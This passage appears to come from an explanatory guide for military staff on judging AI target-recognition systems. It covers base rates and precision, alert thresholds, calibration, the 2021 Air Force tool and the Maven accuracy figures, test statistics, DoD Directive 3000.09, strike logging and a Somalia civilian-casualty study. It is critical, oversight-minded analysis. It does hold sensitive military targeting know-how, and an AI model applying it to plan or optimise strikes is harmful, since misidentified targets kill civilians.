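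Filling in the table requires knowing the right answers. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, points out that a person can check a classifier's label against the sensor data, but nobody can know in advance whether a proposed plan will work. A plan that fails may still have been the best one available. These measures therefore suit labels on objects much better than forecasts or plans. Even for objects, "real target" in the table means only a vehicle of the kind the force is looking for, and the law does not always allow the force to attack such a vehicle.

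### When targets are rare

The low precision in the example comes mostly from the base rate, the share of all observed objects that are real targets. On those roads it is 1%. Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, is applied to 10,000 vehicles close to the front, where 2,000 are real targets. It flags 1,800 of the targets and 400 (5%) of the other 8,000 vehicles. About 82% of the 2,200 flagged vehicles are targets, so precision is more than five times as high as in the first example, even though accuracy has fallen from 95% to 94%.

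The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Recall divided by the false positive rate is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a target by 18. On the rear roads, odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, a probability of 15%. Near the front, odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, or 82%.

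Where targets are rare, high precision requires a very low false positive rate. To reach 90% precision on the rear roads with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only 10 of the 9,900 other vehicles, a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its current rate is about fifty times higher.

A force can also lower the base rate by destroying targets. If it destroys 1,900 of the 2,000 targets near the front and the enemy does not replace them, 100 are left among 8,100 vehicles. The classifier now flags 90 of those targets and still flags 400 vehicles that are not targets, so precision drops to 18%. The software has not changed, and the staff have spent weeks seeing four out of five flagged vehicles turn out to be targets.

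Nobody knows the exact base rate in a war, but analysts can estimate it by checking a random sample of everything the sensors saw, including what the classifier did not flag. A rough range is often enough. If between 0.5% and 2% of the vehicles on a road are targets, this classifier's precision there is between 8% and 27%, which is too low to treat a flag as near-proof. This calculation assumes that the false positive rate stays at 5%, but the rate will probably be higher on a road full of buses than in an empty desert. Testers therefore need to measure it on civilian traffic in the area where the force will fight.

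Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss a version of the base-rate argument that Manson heard from people planning for a war at sea. The planners argue that if commercial ships have had time to leave a declared area, almost everything still there is hostile, so a classifier that can show only that something is present may be good enough. The arithmetic is right if the ships really have left. But a fishing boat whose crew never heard the warning is no less likely to be flagged than it was before the other ships left. High precision means that there are few such boats, but it does not protect the people on one of them. Manson notes that a force would also have to be very careful of its own vessels.

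### Setting the alert threshold

A classifier gives each object a score, and the software flags the object when its score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also flags more objects that are not targets. The next table shows three thresholds for the rear roads. The figures for the high and low thresholds are invented, and the table assumes that an analyst needs two minutes to check each flag.

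| Threshold | Targets flagged | Targets missed | False flags | Precision | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% | 53 |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 20 |
| High | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% | 3 |

No threshold is best on every measure. Only a better model or better images can reduce both missed targets and false alarms at once. A contractor who changes the threshold between demonstrations can report a large gain in recall one month and in precision the next without improving the system. A commander should therefore ask for both figures at the same threshold, and whether the force will use that threshold.

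The two kinds of error endanger different people. When the system misses a rocket launcher, the troops and civilians within its range are in danger. When it wrongly flags a vehicle, an analyst spends two minutes checking it, and if the check fails, people in or near the vehicle can be killed. Sometimes those people are on the attacker's own side. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how an American Patriot battery in the Iraq war identified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both airmen. The Royal Air Force's inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the autonomous operation of the batteries.

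These groups do not have equal influence on the threshold. Friendly troops will complain about launchers the system missed, and analysts will complain about too many false flags, but the people in a wrongly flagged bus have no way to complain. The threshold is likely to drift towards what suits the troops and analysts unless the commander sets it deliberately and writes down why.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alert. A low threshold makes sense if an alert only sends a drone back for another look, but much less sense if it puts a vehicle on a list for attack. For labels such as "school" or "ambulance", the threshold should usually be low, because a false "school" label wastes some of a reviewer's time, while a missed school may remove the last warning before a strike.

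### Checking confidence scores

Confidence scores can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, which means that about 80% of the labels with a score of 80% turn out to be right. Users naturally read "launcher, 80%" as a four-in-five chance that the object is a launcher, even when the scores are not calibrated.

To check this, testers take labels whose correct answers they know, group them by score and count how many in each group are right. These invented results cover 1,000 labels:

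| Confidence score | Labels | Average score | Correct labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 200 | 55% | 104 | 52% |
| 60–69% | 150 | 65% | 90 | 60% |
| 70–79% | 150 | 75% | 99 | 66% |
| 80–89% | 200 | 85% | 142 | 71% |
| 90–100% | 300 | 95% | 231 | 77% |

Labels with higher scores are right more often, so the scores are informative. But they are too high in every group, and the gap between score and accuracy widens from 3 points in the lowest-scoring group to 18 in the highest, where a busy analyst is least likely to question the labels. The average gap over all the labels, which technical reports call the expected calibration error, is 10.9 points. A small average can hide a large gap in one group, so the table is worth asking for as well.

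Developers can often correct this kind of overconfidence by rescaling the scores against fresh labelled images, without retraining the model. A label that used to show 95% would then show 77%. Rescaling does not make the model better at telling targets from other things. For example, a model that gave every vehicle on the rear roads a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated there, but its scores would not help anyone distinguish targets from other vehicles.

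Calibration also depends on the base rate, which briefings on confidence scores can easily leave out. Suppose the scores are well calibrated near the front, where one vehicle in five is a target. Before the classifier examines a vehicle there, the odds that it is a target are 1 to 4. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the image has multiplied the odds by 16. On the rear roads, where one vehicle in 100 is a target, the odds start at 1 to 99, and an identical image would raise them to only 16 to 99. The screen would still show 80%, but the chance that the vehicle is a target would be about 14%.

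In the field, nobody has labelled the images in advance, so Pfaff and colleagues suggest checking confidence scores against analysts' corrections. If the scores are calibrated, analysts should overturn roughly 20% of the labels that carry 80% confidence, and a very different rate calls for an investigation. The check takes little enough work to run every week, but it measures whether analysts agree with the model, not whether the model is right. If they overturn only 3%, the model may have become better than its scores suggest, or the analysts may have stopped checking the labels. One way to find out is to give some of the same images to analysts who cannot see the model's labels.

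### Why a model can be confident about something new

Many classifiers compute a raw score for each category and then turn the raw scores into percentages that must add up to 100%. The usual formula, called softmax, is:

confidence in one category = e^(its raw score) / sum of e^(raw score) over all categories

Suppose a model that classifies images as launcher, truck or tank receives an image of a construction crane, which was not in its training data. Its raw scores might be 4.0 for launcher, 1.0 for truck and 0.5 for tank. The formula turns these into about 93%, 5% and 3%, which add up to 101% because of rounding. The 93% means that the crane fits "launcher" much better than it fits "truck" or "tank". It does not measure how closely the crane resembles any launcher in the training images.

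Adding a "background" category helps only if the training images taught the model to put cranes there. Some classifiers score each category separately, so all the scores can be low. But a new object may still score high, because training adjusted the scores only for objects in the training images.

Pfaff and colleagues hold that a dependable system lowers its confidence when the data it receives differs from its training examples. That is a sensible requirement, but a calibration table made from familiar images cannot show whether a system meets it. Testers have to include objects and conditions that the developers deliberately left out of training, such as cranes or a new type of launcher, and check the system's confidence scores. This tests for the danger of **distribution shift**, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used.

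### The Air Force test of 2021

The best-known military example of misplaced confidence is the Air Force targeting tool trained on the wrong data, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in December 2021. Most later accounts come from Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest, *Radar Sweep* (2021), picked up that month. The tool did well with slanted views of a single surface-to-surface missile. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy dropped to "maybe about 25 percent", in Simpson's words, while its own confidence was 90%.

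The 90% was therefore never a measured success rate. *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, a Spanish-language summary from the Argentine defence university UNDEF, presents it as the model's performance in good conditions, which then fell to 25%. That version suggests using the model only in good conditions. But according to Simpson, users could not tell from the model's scores that conditions had worsened, which worried him more than the low accuracy. Military Times says the tool scored 25% in real conditions, which goes slightly beyond Defense One's original description of a test with a different sensor.

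The story is well enough sourced to establish that a model can be confidently wrong when the viewing angle and number of missiles change. It doesn't establish much more, because Simpson gave a rough figure in a talk, and the article does not report how many images were in the test or whether "accurate" referred to recall, precision or something else.

### The Maven figures from 2024

The most widely repeated accuracy figures for an AI targeting system come from a 2024 Bloomberg article. According to a news item on Nordot, soldiers using various kinds of imagery could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time. The AI system, Maven, was closer to 60%, and fell to 30% in snow.

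Other accounts of the same article differ on what the 60% measures. Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) ties it to tanks in good weather. Military Times gives it as the overall rate for all kinds of objects, with a rate below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, also refers to "objects". It adds that the people in the comparison were analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts, which would help explain the trouble with snow. The version about tanks is the most specific, and a rate for one kind of vehicle should not be applied to everything Maven looks for.

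"Identifies a tank 60% of the time" sounds like recall. If so, Maven missed 40 of every 100 tanks. The accounts don't give a false positive rate, and without one the precision could be almost anything. On a road where 1% of vehicles are tanks, a system with 60% recall would have a precision of 11% if it wrongly flagged 5% of the other vehicles, and 86% if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of them. The accounts also omit the number of images and how well the analysts did in snow. Comparing Maven's 30% in snow with the analysts' 84% is unfair because snow makes tanks harder for people to see too.

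Articles about the Iran war have since cited these figures, but they are not results from Iran. Military Times reports them in the present tense in a story about the Minab school, although it names the 2024 report as their source. Maven's models have changed since then, and accuracy at recognising a tank in a snowy field is a poor guide to how well software recognises a missile base. The figures also do not explain the school strike, in which the known error was in a target record.

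Retraining can quickly change a classifier's performance. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models were not adapted to the country, snow or tanks, Manson told Bateman. American staff collected more satellite images, asked companies such as Microsoft to retrain the algorithms overnight, and began to find Russian vehicles. Manson told Democracy Now! that the Americans came to identify Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could, and that in one case the Ukrainians hit a launcher 18 minutes after the tip. This account of success comes from people involved in the work and does not include a count of wrong tips.

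More recent accounts describe performance without giving accuracy rates. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but this refers to the whole platform and may have little to do with how often its labels are right. Manson gives a less favourable account of target recognition on board drones. Developers adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese warships, and the algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer, but Bateman and Manson discuss the effort as not yet successful, partly because it proved difficult to fit the software to many kinds of drone.

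The Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer accuracy figure for Maven's classifiers. The 2024 figures are probably out of date after more than two years of new data and better models, but no public evidence shows how much they have changed, or for which objects. A commander with access to the system should ask for the current test results rather than rely on the 60% figure.

### A fair human baseline

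Analysts, with 84% recall against the machine's 60%, were probably better on images they had time to examine. But a staff that can study only a tenth of its imagery will find 84% of the tanks in that tenth, or about 8% of all the tanks if they are evenly spread. Software that scans everything with 60% recall will flag more than seven times as many. A fair comparison therefore fixes the amount of imagery and the hours available, and gives analysts the same radio intercepts and older reports they would have at work. It should also test them late in a shift, since fatigue affects only the analysts.

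The share of tanks found also depends on how a headquarters combines analysts and software. Suppose analysts examine only what the software flags, and recognise 84% of the real tanks among the flags. They find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50% of the tanks, fewer than either would find alone on the same images. If analysts examine everything and then add the software's detections, the combined recall could reach 1 − (0.16 × 0.40), or about 94%. Both figures assume that people and software make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both will miss a tank under a good camouflage net, so the gain from combining them will be smaller. The second method also adds the software's false flags and requires analysts to examine everything, which the headquarters had no time to do.

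Defenders of AI targeting sometimes use the worst human mistakes as their baseline. One example, described in Lawfare, is the American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after the attackers misidentified the people they were watching. Such cases show that human judgement is not a perfect benchmark, but they do not give an error rate, because nobody has published how many comparable decisions were right. They are also failures of a whole process, from the first sighting to the approval, so it makes sense to compare them with the whole process that uses AI, not with a classifier's score on a set of photographs.

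Two systems with equal error rates can pose different risks to civilians. If analysts mostly mistake one kind of military truck for another, and a classifier mostly mistakes buses for military trucks, the classifier would put civilians at much greater risk even with the same precision. The baseline test should count mistakes involving civilian objects separately, for both people and software.

### The model card and its gaps

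Pfaff and colleagues propose a model card to give commanders this information in a standard form. The card is a short document in which developers describe what a model does, what data it was trained on and where it should not be used. It has sections on performance, safety and security. Pfaff and colleagues compare reading one to reading a soldier's record and evaluation, and they want the staff to brief everyone concerned on the card before the force starts using the model.

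The sample card describes a model that sorts tracked vehicles in satellite images into six classes, such as main battle tanks, self-propelled howitzers and mine-laying vehicles. It was trained on 15,000 labelled commercial images taken between 2000 and 2019, none of which show one adversary's newest tank. The card rules out using the model on images that lose details smaller than 75 centimetres or were taken more than 25% (presumably meaning 25 degrees) from vertical. An analyst must confirm or reject every identification. The system numbers each detection and logs the model's label and the analyst's decision under that number.

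If the next satellite pass will be at too shallow an angle, staff who have read these entries will know beforehand not to rely on the labels and can ask for a drone flight instead. A similar entry on viewing angles might have warned users of the Air Force model before they switched to an overhead sensor.

The card also translates confidence scores into words. A score from 80% to just under 95% becomes "very likely", and anything higher becomes "almost certainly". The card states that the scores are calibrated but has no table showing this. The words are easier to use in a briefing than numbers, but they make an uncalibrated score more persuasive. At 90% confidence, the Air Force model's wrong labels would have been reported as "very likely". Below 45%, the sample model does not classify an object. The developers set this alert threshold for every mission without stating how many real targets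 are left unclassified as a result.

The sample card is meant to let commanders judge a model, yet its performance section contains no performance figures. It lists the six classes and the form of the output but omits recall, precision and the false positive rate. A real card might well include these figures, but people copy templates, and a contractor could fill in every line of this one without disclosing how often the model is wrong.

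The model's test images come from the same collection as its training images. The developers kept them out of training, which is good practice, but they share the collection's gaps, so a good result would not show how the model handles the missing tank or a new landscape. The card nevertheless lists the intended use as all biomes, meaning every kind of natural environment. According to the card, the developers broke down performance only by vehicle type, not by lighting or image sharpness, so a commander cannot tell whether the model works at dusk.

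All six classes are military, and the card does not cover how the model handles other tracked vehicles, such as bulldozers and excavators. The developers also did not train the model to distinguish friendly vehicles from enemy ones. This limitation appears under reliability, halfway down the page, but it belongs in the first line given what happened in the Tornado case.

A better card would list the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each class and each set of conditions the force expects to meet. The test would include civilian look-alikes and use the same threshold the force will use. The card would also include the calibration table and identify who ran the test, because a developer has an interest in the result. It would give the precision figure with the base rate in the test images, so that staff can recalculate precision for their own area.

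Each card covers one model, so users of the Maven Smart System would need a card for each of its classifiers and a way to see which classifier produced the box they are looking at.

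## Testing before use and tracking results afterwards

A recall or precision figure measures how a system performed in a particular test. Whether the system would perform as well in other conditions, such as at a farm in January, depends on which images the testers chose, who operated the system, and how many launchers and buses the test included.

### From a statement of use to a retest

Testing starts with a written statement of what the system is for. In the launcher example, the job might be to find truck-mounted rocket launchers on winter farmland, in daylight video from a drone flying below 3,000 metres, and to send each detection to an analyst. The staff should also decide then what counts as an error and how many they will accept. If they wait for the results, they will be tempted to settle for whatever the system achieved. A contractor whose model missed ten launchers under nets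 may persuade them that finding netted launchers was never part of the job.

Testers should use images the developer has not seen. They need to hold back whole flights, vehicles and places, because setting aside a random tenth of all frames would put nearly identical frames from one flight in both the training and test sets. Someone other than the developer should keep the held-back images.

Held-back images also become a less reliable test with repeated use. Suppose a contractor submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and testers score every version on the same 200 images. Luck will move most scores by a couple of points. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score about 94%, but it would score about 90% on new images.

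The next step is to test the system in the terrain and weather where the force expects to fight, with ordinary civilian traffic on the roads. The detection accuracy of Maven's first models fell below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to figures from Katrina Manson's book that appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). A force often can't test on the enemy's ground before a war, but it can use similar ground at home and then treat the first weeks of deployment as part of the test, with analysts handling every detection as an unconfirmed lead.

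A classifier that performs well when tested alone may still lead headquarters staff to make worse decisions. To check for this, testers can give the same cases to two randomly assigned groups of staff and show the system's labels to only one group. Suppose the staff without labels correctly reject 19 of 20 buses as targets, while those who see each bus labelled "launcher" reject only 14. The labels have made the staff's decisions worse, and testing the classifier alone would not have shown this. Both groups need a realistic workload, including a night shift, because people with plenty of time catch mistakes they would otherwise miss.

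Testers should then make the inputs worse on purpose. They can blur the video, delay the radar feed by five minutes, cut off the intercepted signals or shift every position by 200 metres. Deliberate deception by an enemy requires separate tests. A system that degrades safely will lower its confidence scores or warn its users as its labels become less accurate. The Air Force tool that kept reporting 90% confidence would have failed this test. The operating instructions should include the point at which errors exceed the agreed limit, for example as a minimum visibility.

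A force should retest the system after every update. The method that takes the least work is to run the old and new versions on the same images and study the cases where they disagree. Suppose that on 2,000 images the new model corrects 90 of the old one's mistakes but makes 40 new ones, which raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. If 30 of the new mistakes are buses labelled as launchers, the staff may still reasonably keep the old version. Developers can automate this comparison and repeat it for every update. The trials with staff take much longer, so a force might reserve them for updates that change what users see or which objects the system looks for.

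### What an error-free test proves

Contractors like to report that a system made no mistakes in testing. How much that proves depends on the number of trials.

Suppose the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chance of an error in another. The chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

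(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a system makes no mistakes in 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 3/300, or 1%. The system may be much better than that, but the test can't show it. A system with a 1% error rate would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 trials. In a campaign that attacks 1,000 targets on its first day, that rate means about ten mistakes that day.

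| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed if one error occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The last row applies to the rear roads in the earlier example, where only one vehicle in 100 is a target and the classifier needed a false positive rate of 0.1% for 90% of its flags to be right. To demonstrate that rate, testers would have to show the classifier about 3,000 vehicles that are not targets without any false flags. A classifier with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would nearly always fail, because it would be expected to flag three of them. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 28,000.

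Demanding a perfect score can therefore lead a force to reject good systems. In a 300-trial test, a system with a 0.1% error rate has about a 26% chance of making at least one error. If the testers instead plan 473 trials and allow one error, they can still rule out a 1% error rate, and the good system's chance of failing drops to about 8%. They have to choose this rule before testing starts. If they run 300 trials, see an error and only then decide to continue, they have given the system a second chance, and the figures in the table no longer apply.

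In practice, most of the difficulty is in making the trials independent. If the 300 trials use 30 images of each of ten launchers, the result is weak evidence of how the system will perform on an eleventh. In the worst case, where all the images of one launcher succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten trials and the upper limit is 26%. (The rule of three would give 30%, because it is less exact for small numbers of trials.) The trials also have to come from the conditions being assessed. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over five combinations of season and sensor, each combination gets 60, and no failures would leave an upper limit of about 5% for winter farmland.

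Simulation can run thousands of trials overnight and is very useful for finding faults. But simulated trials have the same weakness as computer-generated training images, so even 10,000 error-free ones can't replace the 299 real ones unless someone has shown that the system's errors in simulation match its errors in the field.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on testing such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a crew launches at a particular tank is semi-autonomous.

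Developers must test both kinds of weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, stay within the time and area its commander intended, and rarely fail badly. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within those limits, it must break it off or get further input from its operator. Once a weapon is in use, the military service that owns it must test any later changes and monitor whether the weapon or its surroundings have changed enough to require more testing. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram weapons that use AI with new data.

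The directive sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. Its definitions describe the aim as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and officials decide what is acceptable for each weapon. This is reasonable, since a missile-defence gun and a drone that hunts vehicles need different standards. But it also means that a commander cannot infer how often a weapon is wrong from its compliance with the directive.

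The rule on human judgement is also open to interpretation. Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot, so even the launcher-hunting drone described earlier might comply.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Major changes to the algorithms, targets or places of use require new approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect bases and ships from incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but this waiver does not cover the separate section on testing.

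The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it appears not to cover software that only recommends targets to people, though the boundary is unclear. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to point out or rank targets. The directive therefore covers a classifier built into a tank's gunsight but apparently not the same classifier in a headquarters, even though its mistakes could kill the same people. The Maven Smart System can send a fire order to a gun once a person approves it, and it is unclear from the text whether that makes it part of a weapon system.

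International talks have left a similar gap. The definition under discussion at the United Nations covers only systems that both select and attack a target. The Geneva talks ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026).

Decision-support software comes under the Pentagon's general principles for AI, which call for testing throughout a system's life. A 2021 memo on responsible AI adds six tenets, including real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of the tenets for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, points out that the memo is not a department instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the review surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 projects. Four said their projects'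 requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, officials who don't know whether a system will be monitored are unlikely to have designed the logs that monitoring needs.

### The order to revise the directive

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, citing the rapid development of AI. It also calls for the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command.

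The deadline was 3 September, but by early December there was no sign of a published revision. The department may have completed one without releasing it. In April it approved new joint targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the public learned of the changes in June from a Bloomberg article, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A commander should therefore ask the department's lawyers which version of the directive is in force, and work from the 2023 text unless they identify a newer one.

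The case for faster fielding is that a base without a working defence against drones may lose people while it waits for officials to approve one. By the time a two-year test ends, the enemy may also have changed its drones, making the results less useful. Defense Secretary Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone systems, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises, tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Under the memo, officials must accept relevant test results from other services, and may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. They will issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk.

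Much of this is sensible, since repeating a sound test just because a different service ran it mostly wastes time. The danger is that officials may not treat a new environment as a "material change". Moving an ordinary gun to another country may change nothing important, but a classifier that worked in the desert may fail in snow even if its code is the same. Interim approval also works only if somebody collects results while it is in force and has the authority to withdraw it. The memo concerns defences against drones, where a false alarm will often do less harm than in attacks on vehicles or buildings, so it would be a mistake to apply its balance of risks to all targeting.

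Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the revision a week after Trump's order. In a letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he warns that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argues that American forces depend on bases and flight routes in allied countries, and that an ally may withdraw permission to use them after a deadly accident. That would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident deliberately by manipulating a system that the Americans had fielded too quickly.

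Gallego wrote his letter before any draft was public, so he could identify risks in a possible revision but could not show that the revision would create them. A 90-day deadline does not prove that officials will lower the standards. His questions are still valuable because two of them specifically concern decision-support systems. If the new directive speeds up weapons testing but still leaves out that software, it will miss much of the AI that American forces now use to choose targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive's definitions, and any update ought to settle whether they should include such software.

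### Who carries out the tests

The Pentagon has an office for operational testing, which means testing with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 to be independent of the people who develop and buy weapons. Under the directive, its director sets standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans for major programmes, and decides what data the services must collect after the weapons are fielded.

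In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered this office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that it had duplicated work done elsewhere. Its duties under the directive did not change, so fewer people now carry them out while the number of AI projects grows. No public record shows which tests of AI targeting the office has dropped or shortened because of the cuts. The cuts give a commander reason to ask who evaluated a system, but they are not evidence that any particular system went untested. The group that helps teach the guidelines on responsible AI is also short of staff. KJZZ reports that it had permission in 2023 to hire ten people and had filled three of those posts by February 2026.

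The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would move some of the testing by authorising a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the proposal largely mirrors a plan Hegseth announced on 30 September. Putting operators, developers and testers together should help them find and fix faults sooner. But officers whose careers depend on fielding autonomous systems would also judge whether those systems are ready, which is the conflict of interest that Congress tried to prevent in 1983.

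The provision is only in the Senate's bill and may not survive negotiations with the House. Democrats take control of the committees on 3 January 2027, and Adam Smith and Jack Reed are in line to chair the two armed services committees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). As described, the provision would decide who runs the tests, but it would not set an error rate or extend the directive's testing rules to decision-support software.

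### What to log

Even a good test covers only the conditions that somebody thought of, so once the system is in use, staff need records that let them work out what happened and how often.

In February 2024, American aircraft carried out 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria in one night. One of them killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. An official said that Maven's algorithms had helped choose targets for the operation. The military later acknowledged that a strike had probably killed al-Rawi, but it could not say whether anyone had used AI for that strike, according to *Проект Maven*, an article on the Latvian news site Press.lv. If that is right, the military could not learn from his death whether its software needed correcting.

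A useful log links each detection to the model version, threshold, sensor, time, place and confidence score. It also preserves what the user saw on the screen, since the next update may change the display. It records who accepted or rejected the label, how long they looked, what other evidence they used, and who approved an attack. Later findings, including reports from journalists and local residents, should go in the same record. The log should also include rejected detections and a random sample of what the system did not flag. Without them, nobody can calculate recall or tell whether the analysts are rejecting real targets.

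Such logs take storage and some of the users' time, and they would be valuable to an enemy who stole them. The software can record most entries automatically. A force that finds the rest too burdensome in combat should at least log every detection that contributes to an attack.

### Why strike results give biased feedback

Checking whether a targeting system's targets turned out to be real is a limited test of the system, because a force looks closely at the results only where it attacked, and it attacked only where the software and the force's staff already agreed.

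On the rear roads, the classifier flagged 585 vehicles, of which 90 were real targets. Suppose analysts approve 100 of those vehicles for attack, and 80 of them are real targets. Burned vehicles are hard to identify, so the later assessment finds only 5 of the 20 mistakes. The official record then shows 95 successes in 100 attacks, although the true figure is 80 and the classifier's precision was only 15%. The record also omits the ten launchers that the classifier never flagged and the ten that the analysts wrongly rejected. If developers use the record as training data, they will teach the next model that 15 civilian vehicles were launchers.

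American strikes in Somalia show how widely official counts of civilian deaths can differ from other estimates. On 1 April 2018, an airstrike near the town of El Buur killed five people, all of whom US Africa Command called "terrorists". A year later, the command admitted that two were a woman and a child. The Intercept (2019) reported that this was the command's first confirmed case of civilian casualties in Somalia. American forces have confirmed five civilian deaths there since 2007, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167. Airwars relies largely on local reports, which can be wrong or come from people with an interest in the conflict. But even if the true number were only half of Airwars' lower estimate, official assessments would have missed about nine in ten civilian deaths.

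The correction may also come too late to be useful. In a report that became public in August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Between the strikes and that report, American forces attacked more than 13,000 targets in Iran. Whether or not software played any part in the Yemen strikes, a staff that waits for official findings before checking its system will leave it unchecked for most of the next war.

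The random samples that analysts check to estimate the base rate give better feedback, provided the analysts don't know what the system or the first analyst decided. Analysts can check these samples within days and don't need an attack to get a result.

### Maven's arrival in Somalia

The most direct attempt to measure what happened to civilians after an AI targeting system arrived is Shabibi's November 2026 investigation for Airwars, which The Intercept co-published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Manson, Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after it. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

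| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reportedly killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the additional strikes, and about 19 from the higher rate.

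The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). If each strike is treated as an independent trial, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

A larger problem is that other things changed at about the same time. Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each one without any AI. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian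 Casualties* (2020) dates the looser rules to March 2017, so the "before" period includes some months under them, and the comparison does not cleanly measure their effect either.

It is also somewhat unclear which deaths the study counts. Its minimum for the four years is 104, yet Airwars' page on the entire campaign since 2007 gives a minimum of 91, counting only incidents with reasonably good evidence or American confirmation. Either the study includes weaker reports, or Airwars has added cases since. Weaker reports would matter most if they were more common in one period than in the other, for instance because more journalists were covering the strikes by 2018.

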